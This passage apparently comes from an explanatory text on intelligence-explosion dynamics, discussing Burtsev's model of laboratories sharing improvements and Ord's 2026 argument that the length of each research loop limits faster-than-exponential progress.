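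In Burtsev's model, laboratories that copy each other's improvements can cross the threshold together. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop of strength 0.7, and improvements copied from the other add 0.4. The combined strength is 1.1, so progress accelerates at both, although neither could sustain it alone. The acceleration ends when the remaining ideas become too hard to find, unless someone discovers a new approach.

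The time each trip round the loop takes also limits how fast progress can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) criticizes economic models for leaving this out. In the table of doublings, a loop of strength 1.2 would make efficiency infinite in less than eight years, because each doubling takes less time than the last. After ten doublings, the next would take only three months, about as long as a single training run takes now. The pace could then keep rising only if companies also trained, tested and deployed each new model faster. Ord concludes that progress could be faster than exponential for a time, but probably only until the loop could get no shorter.
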